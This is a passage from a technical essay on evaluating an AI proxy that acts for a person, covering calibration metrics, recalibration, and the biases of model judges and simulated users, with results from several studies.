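The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the interpretation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. In the 0.9 group, each right interpretation adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81. In the 0.6 group, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total over the hundred cases is 22.2, so the score is 0.222.

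The *log score* is the average of −ln(probability the proxy gave to what happened). A right guess at 0.9 scores 0.105, and a wrong one scores 2.303 because the proxy gave the actual outcome only a 10% chance. This proxy's log score is 0.662, and again lower is better.

The Brier score is useful partly because it splits into three pieces:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the weighted average squared distance from the diagonal, so despite the name, a low value is good. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. *Resolution* is the weighted average squared distance between each group's share right and the overall share right, 69%. Here it is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall share right, and is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.2220.

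The pieces help explain an awkward result. A forecaster that makes the same guesses but states 0.69 every time gets a better score than the proxy on every measure:

| | ECE | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy as it stands | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.662 |
| Always 0.69 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.619 |
| The proxy, with 0.9 relabelled as 0.75 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.607 |

The constant forecaster has no resolution, but it scores better because overconfidence worsens the proxy's score by 0.0135, while the proxy's ability to separate cases improves it by only 0.0054. With the overconfidence corrected, the proxy does better than the constant forecaster on the Brier and log scores, but ECE still does not distinguish between them. The comparison overstates how well both calibrated forecasters perform, because their numbers come from the same hundred cases used to test them.

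A hundred cases are enough to detect this much overconfidence. The 95% interval around 45 right out of 60 runs from about 63% to 84%, which excludes the 90% the proxy stated. But a hundred cases are too few to show that the proxy is right more often when it is more confident. The two groups differ by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 19, so the difference could be luck.

### Why honesty pays under some scores and not others

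Suppose the proxy's evidence supports a probability q that its interpretation is right, but it states p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so stating anything other than q makes the expected score worse. The log score has the same property. Statisticians call such measures *proper scoring rules*. A developer who uses one to train or select proxies therefore rewards honest probabilities.

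A wrong guess at 100% gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite log score. A model that states 100% as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did would therefore fail under the log score on its first mistake. Such a severe penalty is appropriate if a wrong booking would be disastrous. Otherwise, the evaluator can cap stated probabilities at 99% or use the Brier score.

With more than two options, the evaluator should score the probability of every option, including "none of these", by adding up (p − y)² over all the options in each case. If only the top interpretation counted, a proxy could name a reading that is certainly wrong, give it 0%, and get a perfect Brier score. Scoring every option prevents this because the proxy also has to assign the rest of the probability.

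ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. A forecaster that ignores the evidence and always predicts 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. An honest forecaster predicts a different number each time, so without bins each prediction forms its own group, in which the share correct is either 0 or 1. Its ECE is therefore at least one-third.

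Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the measured error and often reduces it. A developer who tunes a proxy to minimise ECE may therefore get one that reports the same confidence for every ticket. Their alternative splits the predictions at a random point into two bins, squares the total error in each, adds the two squares, and averages over all possible splits. Honest probabilities give the lowest expected error on this measure.

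ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is too high in small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated proxy will, by chance, be right slightly more or less often in each bin than its stated confidence implies. If the proxy in the example had been perfectly calibrated, its ECE over a hundred cases would still have averaged about 0.04. The reliability term of the Brier score has the same bias. An evaluator should simulate the score a perfectly calibrated proxy would get and report it next to the result.

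Despite its faults, ECE measures calibration separately, which the Brier score alone does not. A Brier score of 0.21 may come from a calibrated proxy on hard cases or an overconfident one on easier cases. Evaluators should use the Brier score to decide which proxy is better and the reliability diagram to see where a proxy's confidence is wrong.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give a percentage confidence for each answer. Five of them had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would have got by picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% (lower is better). The top two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The tie at the top is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the most accurate model is not the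 best calibrated, especially as the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The reversals further down the table are more convincing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

A proxy's probabilities should be compared with a baseline, just as its guesses should. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested fourteen *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of text. Each model received eleven facts about a Lithuanian employee, such as age, job and sector, and predicted that person's answers to 68 survey questions. Under a proper scoring rule, all fourteen did worse than a baseline that used the frequencies of other respondents' answers as its probabilities.

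The main reason was that the models' average probabilities differed from the real frequencies, which recalibration could largely fix. The other reason, which is harder to fix, was that the facts barely helped predict how a particular person would answer. A statistical model trained on the same facts about other employees improved on the frequencies by only 1%.

### The Luxembourg news-comment study

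The closest published test of calibration for predictions about individuals is Schwager and colleagues' study of likes and dislikes on the news site RTL.lu. The model wrote 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike, and its confidence was the rescaled probability of the more likely digit. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 users. The researchers trained the fine-tuned versions on 57,185 reactions by 3,247 other users, so the data were split by person.

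| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 0.590 | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 0.491 | 0.165 | 0.281 |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| 3-billion, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.009 | 0.188 |
| 8-billion, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.006 | 0.162 |

A baseline that predicts a like with probability equal to the user's share of likes so far beat both untuned models on all three measures. The smaller model was better calibrated than the larger one. Both models' Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The 8-billion-parameter model's ECE was as large as the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so it was overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

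The history baseline is rather weak. About 61% of all reactions in the data were likes, so a forecaster that always predicted a like with 61% probability would have been right slightly more often than the baseline and had a Brier score of about 0.238. The baseline probably does badly on users with short histories, because after three likes out of three it predicts another like with 100% probability.

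The smaller model was slightly less accurate than a coin flip, but its probabilities contained some information. Given one comment the user liked and one they disliked, it gave the liked comment the higher probability of a like 61% of the time, compared with 59% for the larger model. A model can rank comments fairly well and still guess badly if it predicts one answer too often. In that case, moving the cut-off between "like" and "dislike" would raise its accuracy without any training.

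Schwager and colleagues also report that the 8-billion-parameter model became more accurate as the user's history grew longer, while its confidence fell. Because the model started out heavily overconfident, this narrowed the gap between its confidence and its accuracy and probably improved its calibration, though the researchers treat it as a sign that the model's confidence doesn't track its accuracy. After fine-tuning, accuracy and confidence both rose with longer histories.

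Fine-tuning clearly worked, but the study compares it only with the uncorrected models. Relabelling the original probabilities might also have removed most of the calibration error, but it could not have produced the gain in accuracy or raised the share of those pairs that the larger model ranked correctly from 59% to 83%.

These are small open models, so the result doesn't establish how stronger ones would perform. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, itself a lightweight model, was right 69% of the time with no fine-tuning. Its token probabilities aren't available, so the study couldn't measure its calibration. The task was also unusually hard, because the models didn't see the article each comment appeared under, and most of the comments were in Luxembourgish.

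The ECE of 0.006 is also of limited use to anyone choosing a proxy, because it pools all 783 users, with an average of about 18 cases each. It shows that the probabilities were right on average across the group, but not whether they were right for any one user.

### Calibrated for everyone, wrong for her

Suppose a proxy makes equal numbers of bookings for two travellers and states 80% confidence in each booking. It is right on 95% of one traveller's bookings and 65% of the other's, which averages to 80%, so its pooled ECE is zero. But the second traveller gets 35 wrong tickets in a hundred when she was told to expect 20, and the first keeps checking bookings that are almost always right. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. Its remedy, *multicalibration*,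 requires the probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall.

This kind of cancelling happens in practice. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, an open model that chooses from a list of options, on 1,065 items. Its pooled ECE was 0.073, which looks acceptable, but the average ECE per group was 0.143 when they grouped the questions by type and number of options. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Applying a single correction to all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Language models wrote and labelled all the items, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to real decisions, but pooling can hide opposite errors there too.

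There are rarely enough cases to measure calibration separately for each principal. In Khan and Misri's simulations, a perfectly calibrated model could show an ECE of up to 0.20 by chance in a group of 25 cases. A ten-bin reliability diagram for one traveller with 50 cases would be mostly noise.

The *calibration gap*, which is the proxy's average confidence minus its match rate, is a single number and much easier to estimate. A positive gap means overconfidence. At a match rate of about 80%, the gap's margin of error is roughly 18 points with 20 cases, 11 with 50 and 6 with 200. Fifty cases are therefore enough to detect a gap of 15 points but not one of 5. With 200 cases, the evaluator can split the predictions into more and less confident groups and estimate the gap in each. The split should be at the confidence level above which the proxy may act alone, because errors matter most there.

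Other customers' results can help when the principal has few cases. If the developer knows how much the true gap varies between people, the evaluator can move hers part of the way towards the average:

estimated gap = average gap + w × (her gap − average gap)

w = (variance between people) / (variance between people + chance variance of her gap)

Suppose the proxy is overconfident by 5 points on average, and the true gap has a standard deviation of 6.6 points across customers. The traveller's measured gap is 15 points. If that comes from 20 cases, w, the weight on her own gap, is about 0.35, and the best estimate of her true gap is about 9 points. With 200 cases, w is about 0.84 and the estimate is about 13 points. The method works less well for someone very unlike the other customers, because it pulls her estimate towards their average.

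With plenty of data, a separate correction for each person works even better than a shared one. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) reports an ECE of 0.128 on a large set of film ratings before correction, 0.0046 with one correction for all users, and 0.0011 with a separate correction for each user. The shared correction alone removed 96% of the measured error, so a developer can start with a shared correction and adjust it for a particular principal as her cases come in.

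### Recalibrating the proxy

Recalibration replaces a proxy's stated probabilities with ones that match its record. The crudest method, *histogram binning*, replaces each prediction's probability with the fraction of predictions in its bin that the evaluator found to be correct. In the worked example, this changes 0.9 to 0.75.

*Temperature scaling* adjusts all the probabilities with one number, the temperature T. With two options, it raises the odds that the proxy is right to the power 1/T. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. In the example, T = 2 changes the odds for the 0.9 predictions from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. This gives a probability of 0.75, which is exactly how often those predictions were right. But the same temperature lowers 0.6 to 0.55, and those predictions were right 60% of the time. No single temperature can correct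 both groups, although T = 2 still improves the Brier score from 0.2220 to 0.2095.

*Platt scaling* adds a second number, which shifts all the probabilities up or down. *Isotonic regression* fits a staircase-shaped curve that never goes down. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a curve, without a language model, to turn the share of times a person has picked an option into the probability that they will pick it again. The method assumes little else about the curve's shape, but halving its error takes about eight times as many people. It also assumes that all users are alike, so two travellers who each chose the nonstop in eight of their last ten bookings get the same probability, even if one has just retired and now has plenty of time.

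More flexible calibration methods need more of the principal's choices. In Khan and Misri's tests, fitting a separate temperature for each group came close to its best result with 10 labelled cases per group. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression needed about 20, 40 and 80 cases per group, respectively, to reach comparably low errors. With 320 per group, Platt scaling was best. Temperature scaling is the sensible choice for one traveller with a few dozen cases.

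The evaluator must test the correction on cases that weren't used to fit it. In the worked example, relabelling 0.9 as 0.75 brings ECE to zero on the same hundred cases used to fit the correction, even if the proxy was unlucky on them. If the proxy is actually right 82% of the time in that group, its corrected confidence is seven points too low, and those cases won't reveal the error. When cases are scarce, the evaluator can divide them into five parts, fit the correction on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing.

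The test cases should also differ from the fitting cases in the same ways that future cases will. Khan and Misri tried their correction on 33 versions of Laya. The correction helped 31 versions when they split the data at random, but only 21 when they held back a whole dataset at a time. A correction fitted on the traveller's flights may therefore make her proxy's confidence about hotels less accurate. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to another, so the evaluator has to refit the correction whenever the developer rewrites the prompt.

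Unlike a shared correction, separate corrections for different kinds of case can raise resolution, because they change the order of the predictions. If the proxy states 90% confidence for both flights and hotels but is right on 95% of flights and 70% of hotels, correcting each separately gives the traveller a reason to trust it with flights only.

Further training can improve both, but its effect may also weaken on unfamiliar cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained models to state better-calibrated confidence. Combined with repeated sampling, this training cut ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 on questions like those in the training set, and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds of question, where the remaining calibration error is still large.

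### When the principal's own choice varies

If the traveller would pick the nonstop seven times out of ten in the same situation, the proxy should give that choice a 70% probability, even if it understands the traveller perfectly. Schwager and colleagues make this point about likes and dislikes, describing each recorded reaction as one draw from a range of choices the person could have made. Zaller and Feldman proposed a similar theory of survey answers in 1992, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*. In their theory, people average whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, and those may be different next week.

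Measuring calibration against a single recorded choice still works, because over many such cases she will pick the nonstop about 70% of the time. It goes wrong if the evaluator collects several answers per case and keeps only the majority choice. If she answers each case nine times, the majority will be the nonstop in about 90% of such cases, so a proxy that correctly states 70% will look underconfident by about 20 points. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) criticises the same practice where several people label one item and only the majority label is kept. It recommends comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of answers.

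Repeated answers also allow a stricter test. A proxy might state 70% in two cases when she always picks the nonstop in one and picks it 40% of the time in the other. It is calibrated over the pair but wrong about both. If she answers a case k times and picks the nonstop in a share s of them, an estimate of the proxy's squared error on that case is

(p − s)² − s(1 − s) / (k − 1)

where p is the probability it gave the nonstop. The second term removes the part of the difference that comes from her own variation. The estimate is noisy for any one case and can even be negative, so the evaluator should average it over many.

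Her variation also limits how good the Brier score can get. In a case where she picks the nonstop with probability p, the best possible expected score is p(1 − p). Her retest agreement in that case is r = p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Hence, with two options and independent answers,

best possible Brier score = (1 − r) / 2

This holds for the average over any mixture of cases. Retest agreement gave only a range for the best possible match rate, but it determines the best possible Brier score exactly. If her retest agreement is 68%, that score is 0.16. In the worked example, always stating 0.69 scored 0.2139, so better guesses and better-placed confidence could lower the score by at most about 0.054. The recalibrated proxy achieved a tenth of that reduction.

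A calibrated 60% can mean that the traveller really chooses the nonstop six times in ten, or that she is consistent but the proxy knows too little about her. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for home assistants that includes no experiment, argues that an assistant should distinguish these cases. Asking the user can fill a gap in the assistant's knowledge, but asking repeatedly about a choice that really varies will only annoy her. The paper also proposes that the assistant tell her whether a prediction rests on her own history or on other people's.

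*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) builds part of this distinction into a model. The model represents each user's tastes as a range of possibilities instead of a single point, so it can track its uncertainty about a user with few recorded choices.

An evaluator can test whether the proxy's doubt comes from missing information or from the principal's own variation by giving it more of her history and rerunning the same cases. If information was missing, the probabilities should move towards 0 or 100%, and the Brier score should fall. If her choices vary, the probabilities should settle near 60%. If the proxy's confidence on those cases keeps rising with more history while its match rate stays at 60%, it is becoming more overconfident.

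## What goes wrong when the same model is the judge

Every measure so far requires the principal's own choices, and the traveller may not have time to choose between 200 pairs of tickets. A language model can rate 200 interpretations in minutes, so an evaluator might use one as a *model judge*. The evaluator gives it the instruction, the proxy's notes on the traveller and the ticket the proxy picked, then asks whether that ticket suits her.

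Suppose the notes contain three emails in which she complains about the price of flights, and the proxy infers that she would take the $540 layover. But she was complaining because her employer was slow to repay her, and she would have paid $610 for the nonstop. If the judge is the same model reading the same emails, it will probably make the same inference and approve the layover, which shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

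In the simplest kind of judging, the judge works out its own answer and marks the proxy right whenever the two agree. Its error is then

judged match rate − true match rate = share of cases both get wrong in the same way − share the proxy gets right and the judge gets wrong

Suppose a proxy matches the traveller's choice between two tickets in 75 of 100 cases, and each of three judges would also get 75 right if it predicted the choices itself.

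| Judge | Both right | Both wrong | Only the proxy right | Judged match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same notes, same answers | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| Different model, some shared errors | 63 | 13 | 12 | 76% |
| Different model, unrelated errors | 56 | 6 | 19 | 62% |

The true match rate is 75% in every row. The first judge misses all the errors. The second estimates the total almost exactly, but it approves 13 of the 25 wrong tickets and rejects 12 of the 75 right ones. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that this judge works, so any check against the traveller's choices has to be done case by case.

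Published checks on model judges often leave out the principal. In *iPrefBench*, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria for a phone agent's performance, and with a second model on 95.9%. The criteria were fixed in advance, so this is good evidence that the judge can apply them, but it can't show that they describe what a particular user wants. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge agreed 90% of the time with the majority of a group of graduate students about which response suited a user better. None of the students was the user, and they had read the same profile as the judge.

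*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether an assistant had satisfied a user's unstated preferences. It validated the judge by having other models vote on whether the judge had followed its instructions. A second person or model reading the same notes can catch a careless reading, but can't tell that the notes are misleading.

A judge may favour output from itself or its model family, make the same mistakes as the proxy, or be swayed by the proxy's explanation. Any of these can lead it to approve an interpretation that the principal would reject. The evidence is strongest for shared mistakes.

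### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marked wrong.

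With two tickets, the problem is worse than you would expect from the 60% figure. Only one ticket is wrong, so the proxy and the judge agree whenever they are both wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as correct. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This follows from the formula above. A weak model is rarely right where the judge is wrong, so it loses little credit for right answers and gains credit for mistakes it shares with the judge. A strong model is right more often where the judge is wrong, and it loses credit each time. A developer who compares two proxies this way could therefore choose the worse one.

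Adding judges helps much less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies questions such as whether one statement follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using the same reasoning as Kish's design effect:

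effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If k judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, their votes are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes. On the first set of questions φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. As k grows, this number approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand judges this similar would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

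When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. The best single model did as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others, but an evaluator would need the correct answers to identify that model.

People disagreed about many of these questions, so the models may have shared a defensible minority reading. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. And a proxy that acts on a defensible reading still gets the traveller the wrong ticket if she meant something else.

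### Preference for its own answers and its family's

To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate it from quality, since a model that writes better answers should rate them higher. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had trained people score 5,364 answers written by nine models, on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then scored the answers, and the researchers fitted an equation that was roughly

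judge's score = judge's usual leniency + β × human score + γ if the judge wrote the answer + λ if another model in its family wrote it

γ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over another that people consider equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers by around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but enough to reverse the order of two close competitors. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than equally good answers from other models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

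These estimates may be too high because the human raters' scores were noisy. When the judge detects a real difference in quality that the raters miss, the equation counts that difference as bias.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked only at family preference. Models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. For each family, the researchers checked whether its answers won more often when a model from the same family judged them than when the other judges did. The answers were the same in both cases, so their quality can't explain any difference. Simply measuring how often Qwen's judge preferred Qwen's answers to the other families' would make it look heavily biased, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers.

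All four model families did better when the judge came from the same family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. Accounting for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons barely changed the result. Familiarity may be part of the reason. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this shrank the measured preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else may make a text both easier for the judge to predict and more highly rated.

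The size of the bias depends on the judge and on what is being judged. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced relatively little bias. It is therefore safer to ask a model judge whether a ticket costs less than $600 than whether the principal would be happy with it.

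### How much of it is really favouritism

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large Qwen model that preferred its own answers to a Llama model's 52.3% of the time. The Llama model preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, which makes Qwen look biased. But a panel of three other strong models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers.

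Chen and colleagues call the panel's verdicts *gold judgements*. They measure bias as how often the judge votes for its own output minus how often the panel votes for that output. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion had 2.1.

The gold judgements came from models, so they may contain errors that models share. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, people and the panel gave the same verdict only 74 times, although they preferred the larger model's answer about equally often (63 times for people and 66 for the panel). Chance alone would produce about 54 matches, so kappa is about 0.43.

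A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, propose a control for this called the *Evaluator Quality Baseline*. It has three steps:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competitor's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
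2. Replace the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a different model, and record the probability that the judge votes for that.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. In the second comparison the judge has no answer of its own to prefer, so whatever is left is the extra credit it gives itself.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The smallest Qwen model's results illustrate why. On one benchmark, it voted for its own inferior answer 49.8% of the time, and for another model's inferior answer equally often, so it was in effect choosing at random. That would also explain its very large bias in Chen and colleagues' study. Its own answers were usually worse, so choosing them half the time looked like a strong bias.

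Some self-preference remained after the control, mostly in larger models. On a general-knowledge exam, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42% of the time. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models are less biased, because the two studies count different cases. The 65% covers only the 58 questions that Llama answered incorrectly. A strong model makes few mistakes, so even a marked preference for its own wrong answers hardly changes how often it votes for itself overall.

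Roytburg and colleagues make a good case that earlier work exaggerated favouritism. But the judge misses the traveller's wrong ticket whether it favoured the proxy or couldn't recognise the mistake, and the remedy depends on which happened. If the judge favours its own family, an evaluator can replace it with a model from another family. If the case is too hard for the judge, a replacement will help only if it is more capable or has information that the first judge lacked.

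An evaluator can run the same control on a proxy, using held-out cases in which the proxy misread the principal. The judge rates the proxy's wrong interpretation and a different wrong interpretation from another model. If the judge approves both equally often, it is bad at judging this principal's intent, and switching to a judge from another model family may not help.

### When the proxy explains itself

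A proxy usually gives a reason for its choice, such as "she has put comfort first on every long flight". A judge that reads this reason may accept it instead of checking her bookings. There is much less evidence for this problem than for the others.

The closest study is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Twenty-five models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and then 151 people and three model judges rated the models' responses to users. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

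The judges never saw the self-descriptions, so they can't have been persuaded by them. Models may share an idea of what a responsive assistant is like, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Contreras treats the result as suggestive, which seems right, because it appeared on only one of five traits and the statistical test (p = 0.04) did not correct for testing the other four.

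The proxy's explanation may still persuade the judge to approve a wrong interpretation. People endorsed GPT-4's labels about twice as often when they saw them first, and models state more confidence in an answer that appears to be their own. An evaluator can measure the explanation's effect by having the judge rate each interpretation twice, once with the explanation and once without. Explanations that point to real evidence should help the judge approve more of the right interpretations. If the explanations mainly lead the judge to approve more wrong ones, the evaluator should leave them out.

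### Judging on behalf of a particular person

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, or asked which of two answers was better in general. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* tested in 2024 whether models could judge for a particular individual. Each model read details about a real person, such as their age, education, religion and location, then chose which of two responses that person would prefer or had given. The researchers compared its choice with the person's own.

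| What GPT-4 had to predict | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Which statement fitted a Reddit user's description | 94.6% |
| Which chatbot reply a person had preferred | 72.8% |
| How a person had answered a survey question | 63.5% |
| How a person had responded to an upsetting news article | 59.1% |

GPT-4 averaged 72.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The Reddit task inflates that average because it mostly tests reading comprehension. For example, the description might mention a love of the outdoors and one of the statements a love of hiking. Without the Reddit task, the average is 65%.

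The paper attributes this to thin descriptions. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, reveals little about what they like to drink. Rerunning two of the tasks with only the person's religion produced results that support this explanation. On the survey questions, GPT-4 was right 63% of the time with the full description and 59% with religion alone. On the chatbot replies, it was right 73% of the time either way, so the rest of the description seems to have added nothing there. GPT-4 was probably picking the reply most people would prefer.

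GPT-4's certainty ratings partly reflected how much information it had. On the survey questions, it was right 80% of the time when it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, and 60% of the time otherwise. When it was given only the person's religion, it rated 10 answers that highly, down from 480. But those 480 were only 16% of the total, and on the news articles it was this certain in just 4 of 506 cases. An evaluator who keeps only the high-certainty verdicts gets more accurate judgments, but has none for most of the proxy's decisions.

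The researchers also hired people to predict 300 of the survey answers from the same descriptions, with three people voting on each. They were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The researchers also report that GPT-4 beat people on high-certainty cases, by 79% to 71%. But there were only 48 such cases for GPT-4 and 42 for the people, so the margin of error on that gap is about 18 points, too large to establish that GPT-4 did better. The similar overall accuracy is more useful, because it shows that human annotators who don't know the principal have the same trouble as the model. A judge's agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that it understands her.

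GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better model can't recover information that the description leaves out. In the later PersonaJudge study, a newer model was given people's own past judgements instead of a demographic description, and it still did not reliably beat guessing each person's most frequent answer.

### Simulated users

A developer can also have a language model play the principal. The model makes requests, answers the proxy's questions and rates the result. The developer can run thousands of such conversations overnight, and many benchmarks for agents work this way.

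*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people. In the study, 451 people played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and 31 models played the customers in the same tasks. Both groups dealt with the same customer-service agent.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were easier to help. They tended to give their details at the start, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return, and when the agent made a mistake, they often politely tried another approach instead of complaining. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

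Simulated users also rated conversations more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, and it rated the agent as much more human-like. But it was slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so a single correction for leniency would not fix both kinds of rating.

Stronger models were not reliably more realistic, and neither were four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers also tried a prompt describing how real customers behave. In a small test on 50 tasks, some of the simulator's behaviors became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

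The researchers gave participants goals to pursue while playing customers, so the study can't show how well a model imitates a person's own preferences. Some of the agent's failures may also reflect participants who forgot a detail or lost patience with a task that didn't matter to them. But the simulators knew exactly what the customer wanted and still behaved unlike the people playing the same part. A model playing the traveller would have a harder job, because it would also have to guess what she wants.

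The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine points. If a developer reports that a proxy improved by five points with simulated users, a change of simulator could explain the gain, so it is worth checking for that first.

Testing a proxy against a simulated principal brings back the original circularity. If the developer builds the simulated traveller from the same notes the proxy reads, she will confirm that she wanted the cheap ticket, since that is what the notes suggest. Simulated users are still useful for finding crashes, loops and forgotten instructions, because a tester can recognise those without knowing the traveller.

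### Which remedies help

Running the same judge again helps very little, because a model can repeat the same mistake in nearly every run. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt didn't help, and neither did adding more random variation to the models' answers. The panel was worth 2.18 votes with the original prompt and 2.17 with either change. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, perhaps because they shared the faulty reasoning. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects on self-preference and increased it in some Qwen models.

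A panel of judges from one model family is a poor choice because its members share the family's preferences as well as its mistakes. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, an all-Qwen panel's verdict differed from a balanced panel's in 22% of comparisons.

Showing each pair of options in both orders takes little extra work and removes one source of error. Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order changed. A judge with a steady preference and random slips would change its verdict at most half the time. Its chance of doing so is 2p(1 − p), the same formula that gives the traveller's chance of changing her answer on a retest. A higher rate means that the order is affecting the judge's verdicts. Counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the position effect, but the evaluator then learns nothing from that case.

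Using a judge from another family removes the family's advantage, which averaged 6.7 points in that experiment, but does much less about mistakes that the families share. In Kohli's first set of questions, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than before.

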